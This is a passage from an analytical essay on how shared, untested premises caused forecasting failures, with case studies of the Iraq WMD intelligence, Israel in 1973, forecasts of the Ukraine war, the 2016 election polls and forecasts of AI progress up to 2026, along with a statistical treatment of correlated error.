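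In one case an analyst did check the innocent explanation. An Iraqi purchasing agent had ordered autopilots for small drones, together with mapping software that covered the United States. The agencies wrote in the Estimate that the order "strongly suggests" that Iraq was looking into using drones against American territory. The agent claimed he had ordered the software by mistake, because he thought the other parts might not work without it. A CIA analyst looked at the seller's website and at first concluded he was lying, but later found that an earlier version of the site had offered the software as the agent described. By March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that the order's purpose was an open question, but Bush had already warned of drone attacks on the United States in a speech in October 2002.

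### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors, the spinning parts of gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the form of uranium needed for a bomb. After years without firm evidence, the CIA had what it called "compelling evidence" that the nuclear programme was active again.

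The tubes had an ordinary use in rockets. In 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors that it used tubes of the same alloy in its 81-millimetre rockets, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, thought it "highly unlikely" that Iraq wanted them for rockets, because it considered the walls too thick and the required precision excessive. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. They later said they had never received the department's reports.

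The CIA could have found out for itself what the tubes were for. Iraqi engineers had copied their rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the original. In September 2002 the agency rejected the suggestion because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The WMD Commission calls this a textbook example of closing off an investigation too early.

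Most of the technical argument was about centrifuges. The government's Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium but were a poor choice. Iraq's prototype from before the Gulf War, which had carbon-fibre rotors, could separate four to five times as much uranium as a machine built with these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines built with the tubes to make enough material for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country developing a bomb had ever run so many. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that it had built machines with aluminum rotors without much foreign help. Tests of how fast the tubes could spin did not resolve the dispute, because the CIA and the Department of Energy disagreed about the results.

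Every agency accepted that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many CIA and military analysts treated this as strong evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges. It was much weaker than they thought, because choosing between two explanations requires asking how likely the evidence is under each. Iraq would be expected to order tubes with precisely these dimensions if it was making more of its existing rockets, but it had little reason to order centrifuge rotors of the wrong size that happened to fit those rockets.

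It was still puzzling that Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets had needed in the past, and that shortly before the war it was accepting lower-quality tubes made in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear that their superiors would blame them for inaccurate rockets. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and found no evidence of a centrifuge project that would have used them.

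### Who dissented, and from what

The National Intelligence Estimate included dissenting views. The WMD Commission reports the following disagreements about its main judgments:

| Judgment in the Estimate | Agencies that dissented |
|---|---|
| Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges | Department of Energy, State Department's intelligence bureau |
| Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme | State Department's intelligence bureau |
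| Iraq probably intended its small drones to deliver biological weapons | Air Force intelligence |
| Iraq had biological weapons | None reported |
| Iraq had chemical weapons and was making more | None reported |

The agencies argued hardest over the tubes and did not challenge the premise that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons. Analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center did object that the estimate of the chemical stockpile was too high, but their own estimate, which was 10 to 100 tons as late as October 2001, also assumed that Iraq had a stockpile. Their objection never reached the final text, and the people involved disagree about why.

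The Department of Energy correctly rejected the best evidence that Iraq had a nuclear programme, but it did not question the premise and still agreed that there was one. It relied on weaker evidence, including reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger, which turned out to come from forged documents. One of its intelligence analysts later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not restarting its programme.

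### Layering

Layering means building one judgment on another without carrying the first one's uncertainty forward. The agencies did this when they concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. Satellite images showed a particular type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that the trucks were there for chemical weapons. They had seen many shipments, so they inferred that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces. They then inferred that it must have made more within the past year.

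If each of these three steps had an 80% chance of being right, given that the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The conclusion could be somewhat more likely than that, because Iraq might have been making chemical weapons even if a step was wrong. But an analyst who treated each step as settled before taking the next would report 80%.

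The first step was wrong. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that they had been watching ordinary maintenance and supply work. The WMD Commission notes that the trucks could have been there to supply water or put out fires. The apparent rise in activity may also have come only from increased photography. In March 2002 the United States began photographing many more Iraqi sites, including depots it had not regularly covered. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed, and they mistook the additional trucks in the pictures for additional shipments.

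The estimate of Iraq's stockpile had also grown in stages. In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq had 10 to 100 tons of chemical agents, mainly because of discrepancies in its records, and that it could make another 200 tons from ingredients it had not accounted for. By October 2002 their low estimate was 100 tons, the top of the earlier range. The agencies admitted in the Estimate that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, but did not explain that the starting figure came from gaps in Iraq's accounts.

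Analysts' confidence about one kind of weapon even made them more confident about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They changed their minds because of reports of mobile biological laboratories, reasoning that a country hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. Nearly all of those reports came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports but would not let American officers question him.

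There were warnings about Curveball before the war. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of people who invent information, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, they concluded that he had made up his story. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed in Iraq. The agencies had made their judgment about biological weapons "with high confidence", and part of their confidence about chemical weapons also came from him.

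### Would better analysis have reached a different answer?

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that better work on Iraq would have made the intelligence agencies less certain but would not have led them to fundamentally different conclusions. The evidence they needed was also unusually hard to get. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, contrasts Iraq with the Iranian revolution, Jervis's other case. Stolen secrets rarely help to predict a revolution, but the question of Iraq's weapons depended on them.

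The WMD Commission largely agrees with Jervis about chemical and biological weapons. It says that believing Iraq had kept some ability to make chemical weapons was in many ways the only sensible conclusion, and it doubts that more imaginative thinking about Saddam would have produced the right answer. It is harsher about the nuclear judgment. The facts about the tubes were available, and in its view a fair assessment would have found that they were more likely meant for rockets. Without the tubes, the evidence did not make a persuasive case. Jervis's defence is weaker on the nuclear judgment because the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected it at the time.

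Lower confidence would have considerably improved the intelligence on Iraq, even with the same conclusion. An agency that is 90% sure and one that is 60% sure can both conclude that Iraq probably has chemical weapons, but the second tells the president that the chance of error is 40% rather than 10%. A 40% chance of error would also have made it harder to justify ignoring the inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002.

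It is less clear whether this would have changed the decision to invade. Jervis thinks better intelligence would not have led to an effective policy. A review on the CIA's website suggests that the weapons judgments did matter. Officials deferred to the agencies' mistaken judgments on weapons but paid little attention to their accurate work on Iraqi politics and culture. The WMD Commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how the government used them.

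### Israel's "Concept" of 1973

Israeli military intelligence relied on a premise it called the "Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and disable its air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The premise seemed to be confirmed in the spring of 1973, when Egypt appeared to be preparing for war and then did not attack. But it was already out of date, because in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles, so they did not need to destroy Israel's air force on the ground. Israeli intelligence officers were watching for new weapons rather than a change in Egypt's plan, and they took the troops gathering at the canal for an exercise almost until Egypt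 and Syria attacked on 6 October. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, accepted that the Concept might once have been correct, but found that the intelligence branch had not properly re-examined it as conditions changed.

### The right warning about Ukraine and the wrong forecast

In late 2021, Western intelligence agencies detected signs of a possible Russian attack on Ukraine. Their governments made the findings public, partly to deter Russia. Many people in Kyiv found it hard to believe that Vladimir Putin would invade, but on 24 February 2022 he did. The agencies had answered the most disputed question correctly, but almost everyone was surprised that Russia failed to win quickly and that Ukraine fought back effectively.

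In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien call this an analytic failure. They argue that experts greatly overestimated the Russian army, dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting, and expected a short, decisive war. They find the experts' certainty as remarkable as their error.

Western policy depended on the premise that Russia would win quickly. Cohen and O'Brien report that for years some analysts had argued against giving Ukraine crucial weapons, saying Russia would win before the weapons could make a difference. After the invasion, some of Ukraine's allies hesitated to send advanced weapons, partly because they thought Russia might overrun the country first. Acting on such a premise can help make it true, since a country that receives fewer weapons is easier to defeat.

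NIPP's *Documentation* (2024), a collection of policy texts, reprints the report's foreword, in which the historian Hew Strachan lists eight assumptions behind the forecasts:

| Assumption | Strachan's objection |
|---|---|
| The war would be short | Ukraine had been at war since 2014 and had spent eight years preparing for more |
| A successful attacker needs three times the defender's strength, and Russia had it | Attackers rarely have such an advantage, and Russia's invasion force did not |
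| Professional soldiers are better than conscripts | Analysts ignored what Ukrainian soldiers had learned in eight years of fighting |
| Numbers of troops and weapons are a good guide to military strength | They leave out will, morale and intent |
| Conventional war and guerrilla war are separate | Ukraine had prepared to fight both at once |
| Ukraine's size and terrain favoured Russia | Russia had too few troops for so large a country, and the ground near Kyiv was wet |
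| The war was about democracy more than land | Both sides were fighting for territory, so small gains and losses mattered |
| Russia would fight as the United States does | Analysts expected "shock and awe", which is American doctrine |

These assumptions were not equally important. Someone who was wrong about the meaning of territory could still have forecast the first month correctly. The forecast of a quick victory depended far more on the beliefs that Russia could use its superior numbers effectively and that Ukraine could not mount much resistance. Strachan also chooses his examples with hindsight, and his quotations from individual analysts do not show how many others agreed with them.

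The belief in Russia's superior numbers shows how a correct figure can mislead. The published totals gave Russia a huge advantage, but it did not send its whole army. The last row compares the force that the *Financial Times* reported on Ukraine's border in December 2021 with all of Ukraine's active troops:

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
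| Reservists | 2,000,000 | 900,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Russian troops on the border, Ukrainian active troops | 175,000 | 209,000 | 0.8 to 1 |

The last ratio is crude, because Ukraine could not put all its soldiers in the right places and an attacker can mass troops at a few points. It still gives a very different picture from the first. If Russia had spread its force evenly along a front of about 1,000 kilometres, it would have had 175 soldiers per kilometre. Two days before the invasion, Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine's size made an effective defence impractical for its weaker army. Strachan replies that the country's size was a worse problem for the Russians, and that great distances had helped to defend Russia itself in 1812 and 1941.

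Many commentators expected Russia to take Kyiv in a conventional campaign and then face a long insurgency. Strachan thinks this sequence appealed to Americans because it was familiar. The United States had taken Kabul in 2001 and Baghdad in 2003 and then spent years fighting insurgents. The forecast left out the possibility that Ukraine would use small territorial units and sabotage teams alongside its regular army from the first day.

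### Reports that stayed in a separate file

Some Western officers had good information about the Ukrainian army. Training teams from Britain, Canada and the United States worked with it between 2014 and 2022, while it improved its battalions and brigades and planned for territorial defence. According to Strachan, the governments that sent these teams never combined what the teams had learned or used it in their strategic assessments. In Britain, at least, officials filed the teams' reports under defence engagement, which concerns military relations with other countries, and the reports did not reach a higher level.

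UBS had a similar problem before 2008, when its mortgage analysts knew that a small fall in house prices would ruin securities the bank was still buying. In both cases, people in one part of the organization had evidence against a premise that people in another part relied on. The evidence about Ukraine would have been easier to use than anything the agencies could have learned about Saddam's intentions, because it came from allied officers who had worked with the Ukrainian army for years.

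Analysts also paid little attention to Ukraine because they thought of Russia as the opponent. They studied Russian reforms and weapons closely, and a 2016 RAND study on deterring Russia simulated a war in the Baltic states. Strachan says that analysts making pre-war comparisons ignored the Ukrainian army more than they underestimated it. An analyst who knows a lot about one side can easily produce a detailed forecast that depends on a barely examined premise about the other.

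### The analysts' reply

In *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022), analysts of the Russian military answered an earlier version of Cohen and O'Brien's criticism. They concede that Russian forces did much worse than most of them had expected, but warn against sweeping conclusions about Russian military power. Their explanation starts with Russia's leaders, who misjudged the political situation and planned the invasion as though Ukraine would hardly resist. On this view, the analysts may have been roughly right about what the Russian army could do and wrong about how Russia's leaders would use it.

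This is a reasonable defence of their estimate of the army, but not of their forecast of the war, which needed a premise about the Russian plan as well as one about Russian strength. Suppose Russia had a 90% chance of a quick victory with a sensible plan and a 30% chance with a bad one, and the chance of a bad plan was 40%. The overall chance of a quick victory was then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 66%. An analyst who took a sensible plan for granted would have said 90%. Although Moscow's plan was secret, the size of the force on the border was known, and 175,000 troops were few enough to suggest that Russian leaders did not expect a hard fight.

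Other critics say that nobody should expect accurate forecasts of wars. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), a response to Cohen and O'Brien, argues that wars are inherently hard to predict, from how they begin to how they end. Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian armed forces, makes a similar case in a 2024 article. According to Strachan, she starts from the uncertainty of war and judges the analysts more leniently than he does. Strachan accepts that some pre-war predictions looked better by 2024, as the war entered its third year.

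But if wars are so unpredictable, analysts should have been less sure about this one. Jervis says something similar about Iraq, where the agencies' greatest fault was overconfidence. Analysts also had grounds for doubt before Russia invaded Ukraine. Renz urged caution about Russia's military reforms in a 2018 book, and Ofer Fridman and Oscar Jonsson did the same in separate books in 2019. Strachan says that such work had little influence on assessments by governments and think tanks.

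## Errors that many forecasters share

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, ten analysts would probably have given much the same forecast of how the war would go. Averaging forecasts usually helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but it does not remove correlated error, the part of a mistake that all the forecasters share. American pollsters and election forecasters made such errors in 2016, and most forecasters of AI progress have erred in the same direction as one another since at least 2021.

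### How much a crowd is worth

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions, each forecaster's error has variance s², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average forecast's error:

Variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

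As n grows, the term (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays where it is. With r = 0.5, a hundred forecasters reduce the variance to 0.505s². Two independent forecasters would reduce it to 0.5s². The table shows how many independent forecasters a correlated group is worth:

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
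| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | At most 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | At most 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | At most 1.1 |

A false premise that everyone accepts is one source of such correlation. Each forecaster's error then has a common part and a private part, and r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the common part. The common part moves every forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. Forecasters may agree closely because they know a lot or because they rely on the same premise, and the spread of their forecasts doesn't show which.

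### Five forecasts of one election

On election day in 2016, all the main poll-based models favoured Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump, but by very different amounts. Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance. Four other models that *The New York Times* tracked put his chances at 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%, and betting markets put them at 18%. The modellers used mostly the same polls. Silver wrote that his team had taken "weeks of abuse" from people who thought they were overrating Trump's chances.

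A candidate wins the presidency state by state, so a model that combines state forecasts depends on whether polls in different states are likely to be wrong in the same direction. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 23.0% chance in Pennsylvania and a 16.5% chance in Wisconsin. If the two outcomes were independent, his chance of winning both would be 0.23 × 0.165, or 3.8%. If winning Wisconsin guaranteed that he would also win Pennsylvania, it would be 16.5%. *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, explains that treating such similar states as independent is a mistake. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for the same party in 10 of the previous 12 elections.

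A made-up race shows how much this matters. A candidate leads by 3 points in each of five states and needs to win three of them. The error in each state's polls follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the candidate has a 23% chance of losing any given state. The chance of losing the whole race depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between state errors | Chance that the leading candidate loses |
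|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 23% |

Silver's team simulated errors that affected whole regions at once and treated the Midwestern states as highly correlated. That was an important reason for their higher estimate of Trump's chances, but they had also adjusted the polls. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) compared their estimates with the raw data and found that the adjustments favoured Trump by about 1.5 points on average. In the five-state race, cutting the lead from 3 points to 1.5 raises the chance of losing from 8% to 24%, even if the errors are independent. The published probabilities alone do not show how much of the gap came from each choice.

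Princeton Election Consortium's *Final Projections 2016* (2016) put Clinton's lead in the national vote at 4.0 points, plus or minus 0.6. She won that vote by 2.1 points, so the error was about three times the stated margin. Pooling many polls can reduce random sampling error to a fraction of a point, but a margin that narrow leaves almost no room for an error that all the polls share. Daily Kos Elections had logged 1,371 state polls, and its final forecast, published by Votamatic (2016), gave Clinton 323 electoral votes and Trump 215, but Trump won 306.

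One election cannot prove that FiveThirtyEight's 29% was the right probability, but it counts heavily against the most confident modellers, who had given the actual outcome less than a 1% chance.

### What the pollsters had assumed

A committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research investigated the 2016 election polls. Its report, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023), found that the national polls were among the most accurate since 1936. The serious errors were in state polls, especially in the upper Midwest. Polls showed Clinton narrowly ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Trump won all three by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

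College graduates are more likely than other people to answer polls. Pollsters can correct for this by weighting, which here means counting each graduate's answer for less. Many state pollsters did not do so. The resulting error in a candidate's lead is easy to work out:

error = excess share of graduates in the sample × difference between the candidate's lead among graduates and among everyone else

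Suppose graduates make up 35% of voters but 50% of a poll's sample, and Clinton leads by 15 points among graduates and trails by 8 among everyone else. Without weighting by education, the poll overstates her margin by 0.15 × 23, or about 3.5 points. A larger sample would not reduce this error. But if graduates and non-graduates vote alike, omitting the weighting causes no error.

In 2012 the most and least educated voters voted in roughly the same way. Andrew Smith, who directs polling at the University of New Hampshire, told PolitiFact that he had not weighted by education because "it had never been an issue". When he applied the weights afterwards, his results became accurate. Pollsters who did weight by education had a different false premise, that everybody was doing it. One pollster recalled in a Pew Research Center interview about the review that many in the profession had assumed this.

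Late decisions, as well as weighting, contributed to the polling error. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and 17 in the other two states. If they would otherwise have split evenly, they moved the result by almost 4 points in Wisconsin and about 2 in Florida and Pennsylvania. Better weighting could not have corrected for changes after pollsters finished interviewing.

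Forecasters also could not have known in advance which candidate the polls would overestimate. In 2000 and 2012 the polls had underestimated the Democrats, and Kennedy and colleagues compare the direction of the error to a coin toss. But forecasters can allow for the likely size of a shared error without knowing its direction, as Silver's team did.

### The tournament of 2022

Errors in forecasts of AI progress have been more consistent. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts underestimated progress, as did superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the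 superforecasters' were still too low.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

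According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Experts and superforecasters differed most over AI, and few participants changed their minds during four months of debate. Yet the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the debate was unlikely to correct an error that both sides shared in those forecasts.

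By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually happened:

| AI milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
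| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models tend to improve on all four tests at once, so multiplying the four probabilities is as wrong here as it was for Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Multiplying puts the chance that all four milestones would be reached at about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 using the experts'. If the outcomes were linked as strongly as possible, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%. The four misses are therefore much weaker evidence of bad judgment than four unrelated misses would be, though they still count against both groups.

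Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than extending existing trends. General pessimism about technology can't explain the participants' errors about AI, because they were too optimistic about other technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Participants also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

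### The record up to November 2026

Later forecasters had the earlier misses to learn from, and most were still too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
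| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

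Todd's benchmark forecasts were among the more optimistic. He gave a 7% chance of a Millennium-type result by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this point, and there were none.

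Some people instead overestimated the pace of progress. Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. However, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had considered 2027 the most likely year, and their median dates were later. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had considered plausible for that year had not arrived.

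Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members revise their predictions every few months. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their predicted dates had barely changed and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they discovered a large error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

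The AI Futures Project calculated that this meant AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They had previously thought this less likely, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

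They support the new date with several methods, most of which give a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods are not independent. Several extend recent trends at the same company, and the largest influence on the new forecast was METR's report, which gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the recent acceleration is temporary, or METR has overestimated it, most of the methods will be wrong together, this time by being too early.

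### Which premise failed?

The premise that AI would keep improving at its historical rate is certainly load-bearing, and it is the most obvious candidate for a shared error. METR defines a system's time horizon as the time skilled people need for the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. Greenblatt put the historical doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days and the doubling time in 2025 at about 135. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 11 at the older rate and 42 at the 2025 rate, so a forecaster who correctly expected exponential growth but used the older rate would be too low by a factor of almost four.

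Todd says this was a big reason for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. But the change of pace in 2024 can't explain why Steinhardt's forecasters were already guessing too low in 2022. It also doesn't explain the AI Futures Project's error, because its members had built a model in which AI speeds up AI research and so had never assumed a constant rate. They examined several explanations for the model's failure and reached no strong conclusion.

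Other premises could have produced some of the same misses. Todd misread benchmark curves, not realising that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. Others may have expected the computing power needed for a given ability to fall more slowly than it did. Forecasters' assumption that change would be less dramatic than it was fits every case only because it restates the error.

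The mortgage analysts of 2005 left better evidence about their mistake than most AI forecasters did. The analysts published a separate loss forecast for each path of house prices, while most AI forecasters published a single probability or score. To separate the possible causes of their errors, the AI forecasters would have had to say how likely they thought each rate of progress was and what score they expected at each rate.

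Alexander reports that some experts do not think AI forecasting has a special problem. A reasonable argument for this view is that AI results rise and fall together, so a dozen missed benchmarks could amount to one or two surprises, and even a good forecaster is sometimes surprised. The argument gets weaker with each year of misses in the same direction, because forecasters could have adjusted after the first. Machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment did adjust, and Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025.

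### What a tournament cannot score

Tournaments exposed these errors because their organisers asked precise questions and recorded the answers. But a tournament can only expose errors on questions that someone thinks to ask. A tournament in 2006 could have asked whether the dollar would fall by 30%, and a forecaster could have correctly answered no without considering whether the banks were sound.

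In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for tournaments on threats to humanity, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note that questions that resolve quickly may have little to do with the long-run danger, while the most relevant ones may take decades to resolve. Critics had called earlier tournaments games of trivial pursuits. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly objects that clear-cut tournament questions do not represent messy real situations.

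Karger and his co-authors propose a way to pick better questions. If X is the outcome people care about and A is an event that will be settled sooner, they score A roughly as follows:

evidence ratio = |average P(X|A) − average P(X|not A)| / average spread of forecasts within each case

The numerator is the size of A's load, averaged over forecasters. In one illustration, A is AI becoming strong at software engineering by 2030, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The probability of X is 45% if A happens and 10% if it does not. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series makes no difference to X, so that question scores zero. The ratio is useful for ranking the premises on a list, but it depends on the forecasters' own beliefs. A premise will score low if they don't understand its importance, and a premise that nobody has proposed gets no score.

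For questions that will not resolve for decades, the same plan has teams of forecasters predict each other's forecasts, which gives them feedback within days. But two teams that rely on the same false premise will predict each other very well, and Karger and his co-authors acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have had better judgment or just been closer to the majority.

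Accuracy on resolved questions doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also caution in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

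Conditional forecasts would test premises more directly, but they are hard to score, because a forecast of what will happen if a premise fails can't be checked when the premise holds. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and Alexander points out that they could answer large numbers of conditional questions cheaply. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Like human forecasters, they have also underestimated AI progress, so adding more of them to an average may do little to correct that error.

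## Why groups of experts leave shared premises untested

Organisers of forecasting tournaments can pay people to be accurate, but they can't score a forecast about a premise that nobody has mentioned. Philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and economists have offered several explanations of why experts don't test such premises, and these differ over what the experts privately believe. If experts keep quiet to protect their careers, some of them should privately doubt the premise, whereas they would have no such doubts if none of them had noticed it.

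### What a question takes for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses the term "common ground" for what everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes and takes the others to accept. Someone who asks when Anna stopped smoking treats it as common ground that she used to smoke. Any direct answer leaves that premise in place, so a listener who wants to challenge it has to object to the question instead of answering it.

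Stalnaker models the common ground as the set of possible situations in which everything the speakers accept is true. When they accept a premise A, they drop every situation in which A is false. They can then argue about P(C|A), but P(C|not A) does not come up. Stalnaker also points out that people can accept something for the sake of a conversation without believing it, so silence about a premise doesn't show that everyone believes it.

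Both sides in the dispute over the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile presupposed that the stockpile existed. The dispute over the aluminum tubes didn't depend on such a premise, because an analyst could say that the tubes were for rockets and then doubt that Iraq had any banned weapons, though the Department of Energy's analysts never took that second step. Presupposition doesn't fit the case of Lehman's mortgage analysts at all, because they included a fall in house prices in their table.

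An essay in The American Interest on economists' role in the financial crisis gives another example. After the Asian crisis of 1997, mainstream American economists said that poor countries should open up to foreign capital only once they had sound bank regulation. Their watchword was "sequencing", which concerned the order of the steps and took the goal for granted. Yet researchers found no robust link between opening up to foreign capital and economic growth.

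Some people did question the goal. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati wrote a well-known critique of free capital flows, and most Asian governments shut out short-term foreign money after 1997. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that financial development had made the world riskier. The audience, which included Alan Greenspan and Lawrence Summers, showed no sign of taking the warning seriously. Presupposition can explain why nobody raises a premise, but it doesn't explain why experts ignore someone who does. The essay's other explanations are ideology and money. Many economists worked for banks and hedge funds, and by 2007 finance was earning almost 42% of American corporate profits, up from 19% in 1986.

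### Doxa and social silence

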